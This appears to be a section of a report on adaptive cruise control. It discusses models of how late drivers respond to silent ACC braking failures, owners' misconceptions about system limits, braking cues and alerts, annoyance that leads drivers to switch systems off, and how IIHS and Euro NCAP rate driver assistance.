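A silent failure is one in which ACC does not brake and gives no warning. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, tested two explanations for why drivers respond late to such failures. Both explanations use the idea that drivers gather evidence over time and brake when it reaches a boundary, here set to 1:

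change in evidence = (k × surprise − m) × dt + noise

surprise = looming the driver sees − looming the driver expects

Looming is again one divided by the time to collision. The gain k is the weight given to surprise, and m covers everything else that affects the need to brake. With conventional cruise control, drivers expect no looming, so all of it is surprising.

- **Expecting the system to act.** The driver knows roughly how ACC handles a braking vehicle, and that the gap always closes a little before the car slows. Only looming beyond this expected amount counts as surprise, so evidence builds up later.
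- **Lowered arousal.** Watching a system work makes the driver less alert. The driver still finds all looming surprising, but k is smaller, so evidence builds up more slowly.

To test these models, the researchers had 49 people in Sweden follow a van at 100 km/h in a moving simulator. They drove first with conventional cruise control, which never responded to the van, and then with ACC set to a time gap of 2.5 seconds. The van braked six times in each drive. In the ACC drive, the system did not respond the third and sixth times, when the van braked at 3, 3.5 or 4 m/s² depending on the group.

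Drivers braked significantly later when ACC failed than with conventional cruise control. With either system, they responded sooner when the van braked harder. They also responded sooner to the second ACC failure than to the first, presumably because they no longer assumed the system would brake.

The fitted values show how much such a delay can matter. The value of k was 4.8 with conventional cruise control and fell to 1.6 with ACC in the lowered-arousal model. The table applies both values to a van 69 metres ahead that brakes to a stop at 3.5 m/s². It leaves out m and the noise, so the evidence equals k times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the starting gap to the current gap.

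| | k = 4.8 | k = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the driver starts to brake | 56 m | 37 m |
| Time since the van started to brake | 2.7 s | 4.3 s |
| Braking needed to avoid a collision | 3.7 m/s² | 6.4 m/s² |

The alert driver brakes when the gap has shrunk by 19%, which is within the 10 to 20% range at which people notice that a gap is closing. The less alert driver waits until the gap has shrunk by 46% and then has to brake almost as hard as the car can on a wet road.

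The experiment did not settle which model is right. The lowered-arousal model fitted the spread of response times better, and the researchers' measure of fit, which penalises extra parameters, favoured it by about 20 to 1. But the expectation model predicted the average delay using only the values fitted to conventional cruise control, which is more impressive than a good fit after adjusting k. The lowered-arousal model also predicts that the delay shrinks as the van brakes harder, but the data showed only a non-significant trend in that direction (p = 0.17).

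The drivers' answers afterwards support the explanation based on expectation. Asked what had first alarmed them, 27 of the 49 said that ACC had not done what they expected, and 12 said that the van had come too close. Nine had not noticed any failure. The first failure also came after only a few minutes of driving with ACC, which was probably too soon for drivers to be very bored. Lowered arousal could matter much more on a two-hour motorway journey.

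The delay may be longer on real roads. These drivers had just completed a drive in which they had to brake for the van every time, and the van always braked where the road narrowed to one lane. A barrier also kept them from steering around it. Aldugom and colleagues describe a 2023 study of a different ACC failure, unwanted acceleration, in which most drivers steered instead of braking.

If the expectation model is right, how ACC normally brakes affects how soon a driver notices that it has failed. Drivers whose system usually brakes late get used to seeing the vehicle ahead grow large before their car slows, so they will wait longer when the system fails. If the system normally starts to slow early and gently, they can notice sooner that their car isn't slowing. This experiment didn't compare early and late braking, but the prediction follows directly from the model and would be easy to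 test.

### What owners wrongly believe

Many drivers think ACC can do more than it does, so they may expect it to brake when it won't. In a 2007 study cited by Aldugom and colleagues, 99% of ACC users did not know that their system failed to recognise stationary vehicles. Many newer systems do respond to stationary vehicles, but only in some conditions, which makes their limits harder to learn. BlueCruise's speed threshold is one example. A 2021 study found that owners tended to overestimate their systems and did not necessarily know more about the limits than people who had never owned one.

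Drivers' beliefs about ACC affect how quickly they respond. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (2020), 78 drivers used ACC in a University of Iowa simulator. All learned how to operate it, but only half received detailed information about its limits. That half then scored 93% on a test of how ACC works, while the other half scored 66%.

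The simulated ACC did not respond to a work zone, a vehicle ahead that was off to one side of the lane, or a slow motorcycle. Among drivers who switched ACC off, those who knew less about it did so later in all three situations and came much closer to the obstacle. They also had more collisions, though there were few overall. The researchers assigned people to the groups partly by their earlier experience with ACC, so the information may not explain the whole difference.

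The informed drivers were also more likely to switch ACC off when it detected a slow vehicle and correctly started to brake. Knowing the limits of ACC can therefore lead to more takeovers, including unnecessary ones. This is another reason for carmakers not to treat a low takeover count as proof of a good system.

Some drivers, but not all, learn some of this through experience. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022), 39 people who had just bought their first car with ACC took the same kind of test six times over six months. Their average score improved, mainly because they learned more about what the system could not do. Their scores ended up between those of the two groups in the earlier experiment.

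Drivers who initially knew little did not improve, and some got worse. The most worrying were those who knew little but were very confident, because they see no reason to read the manual or keep a foot near the brake. They may not have met the situations that would have corrected their misunderstandings. Somebody who uses ACC only in flowing traffic can drive for six months without approaching a stopped car in an empty lane. In a final simulator session, the test scores did not predict how these owners responded to difficult situations, but the pandemic had reduced the sample, so this is weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference.

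### Is some discomfort useful?

A driver who feels ACC brake learns that something ahead has changed, even while looking at the central screen and unable to see the lead vehicle getting closer. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues cite two studies, from 1998 and 2016, which found that drivers treated ACC's braking as a cue to look at the road. Braking too gradual to notice would remove that cue. Smooth braking may already have misled the two drivers in McLaughlin's experiment who never intervened.

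Alerts can do the same job without any change in the braking. Aldugom and colleagues cite studies in which combinations of sound, light and vibration worked well when ACC could not handle a situation. In a 2007 study they cite, a continuous display of what the system was doing helped drivers judge when to step in. A firmer accelerator pedal is less promising, because drivers using ACC usually don't have a foot on it. None of these alerts helps if the system misses something and does not detect the failure, in which case the absence of braking may be the driver's only clue.

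A braking cue can be useful without being unpleasant. Drivers in McLaughlin's study felt the gentlest braking well enough to rate it, and still found it comfortable. Harder braking would presumably attract attention faster, but the car would have to use it only for hazards. If the car often brakes for shadows and bridges, drivers learn that braking doesn't signal a hazard and press the accelerator.

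If annoyance leads drivers to switch a system off, they also lose any safety benefit it provides. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), commissioned by the motoring federation FIA, collected almost 13,500 survey responses across Europe. Drivers were mostly satisfied with ACC, and 69% used it frequently or always. They trusted lane keeping much less and complained more about its interventions.

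| | ACC | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score | 3.76 | 2.80 |
| Drivers who switch it off | 12.8% | 30.7% |

The survey supports the idea that annoying interventions lead people to switch systems off, but its comparison of lane keeping with ACC is not quite fair. Lane keeping usually comes on with the car, so people who dislike it have to switch it off, while people who dislike ACC can just leave it off. MdynamiX also infers from the high level of use that ACC is improving road safety, but a survey of opinions cannot show that, particularly when crash records provide so little evidence.

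Danish drivers were the most satisfied, complained least about interventions and were less likely to switch lane keeping off. They were also more familiar with the systems, and MdynamiX mentions good roads and an active information campaign by the Danish motoring club. Any of these could explain why they were happier.

### What the safety ratings reward

IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they keep the driver involved (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). Only one, in the Lexus LS, was "acceptable", while two were "marginal" and 11 were "poor".

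To do well, a system must monitor the driver's eyes and hands, give alerts that quickly become more insistent, and slow the car if the driver does not respond. It must not work with the seat belt unfastened or AEB switched off. The driver must also be able to correct the steering without switching off the assistance. None of the criteria covers how smoothly ACC brakes or whether the following gap feels right.

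One IIHS requirement may even make the system more irritating, because ACC must not drive off by itself after a long stop or when the driver is not looking at the road. AAA counted a failure to restart as a problem in its Los Angeles test. IIHS has the better argument when the driver is looking at a phone, since a pedestrian may have stepped in front of the car. A camera that checks the driver's eyes could satisfy both organisations after short stops.

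Euro NCAP's assisted-driving grading, launched in 2020, gave separate scores for how well the car controlled speed, distance and steering and for how well it kept the driver engaged. Only the lower of the two counted, so a car with 90 points for assistance and 40 for engagement got 40. A third score covered what the car did in an emergency or if the driver stopped responding. Counting only the lower of the first two scores is a sensible way to discourage carmakers from selling very capable systems that let drivers stop paying attention. But cars earned points in the ACC tests mainly by avoiding a collision with the vehicle ahead, which they could do with late, hard braking that most drivers would dislike.

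Euro NCAP now treats annoyance as a safety problem. In November 2026 its representative Matthew Avery promised to improve driver assistance, in an interview headlined *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (McNamara, 2026). For ACC, track tests already produce data on peak braking, jerk and the distance at which the car first slows. Testers could start by scoring these as well as whether the car hits the target, so that carmakers would gain points for stopping in a way that drivers accept.
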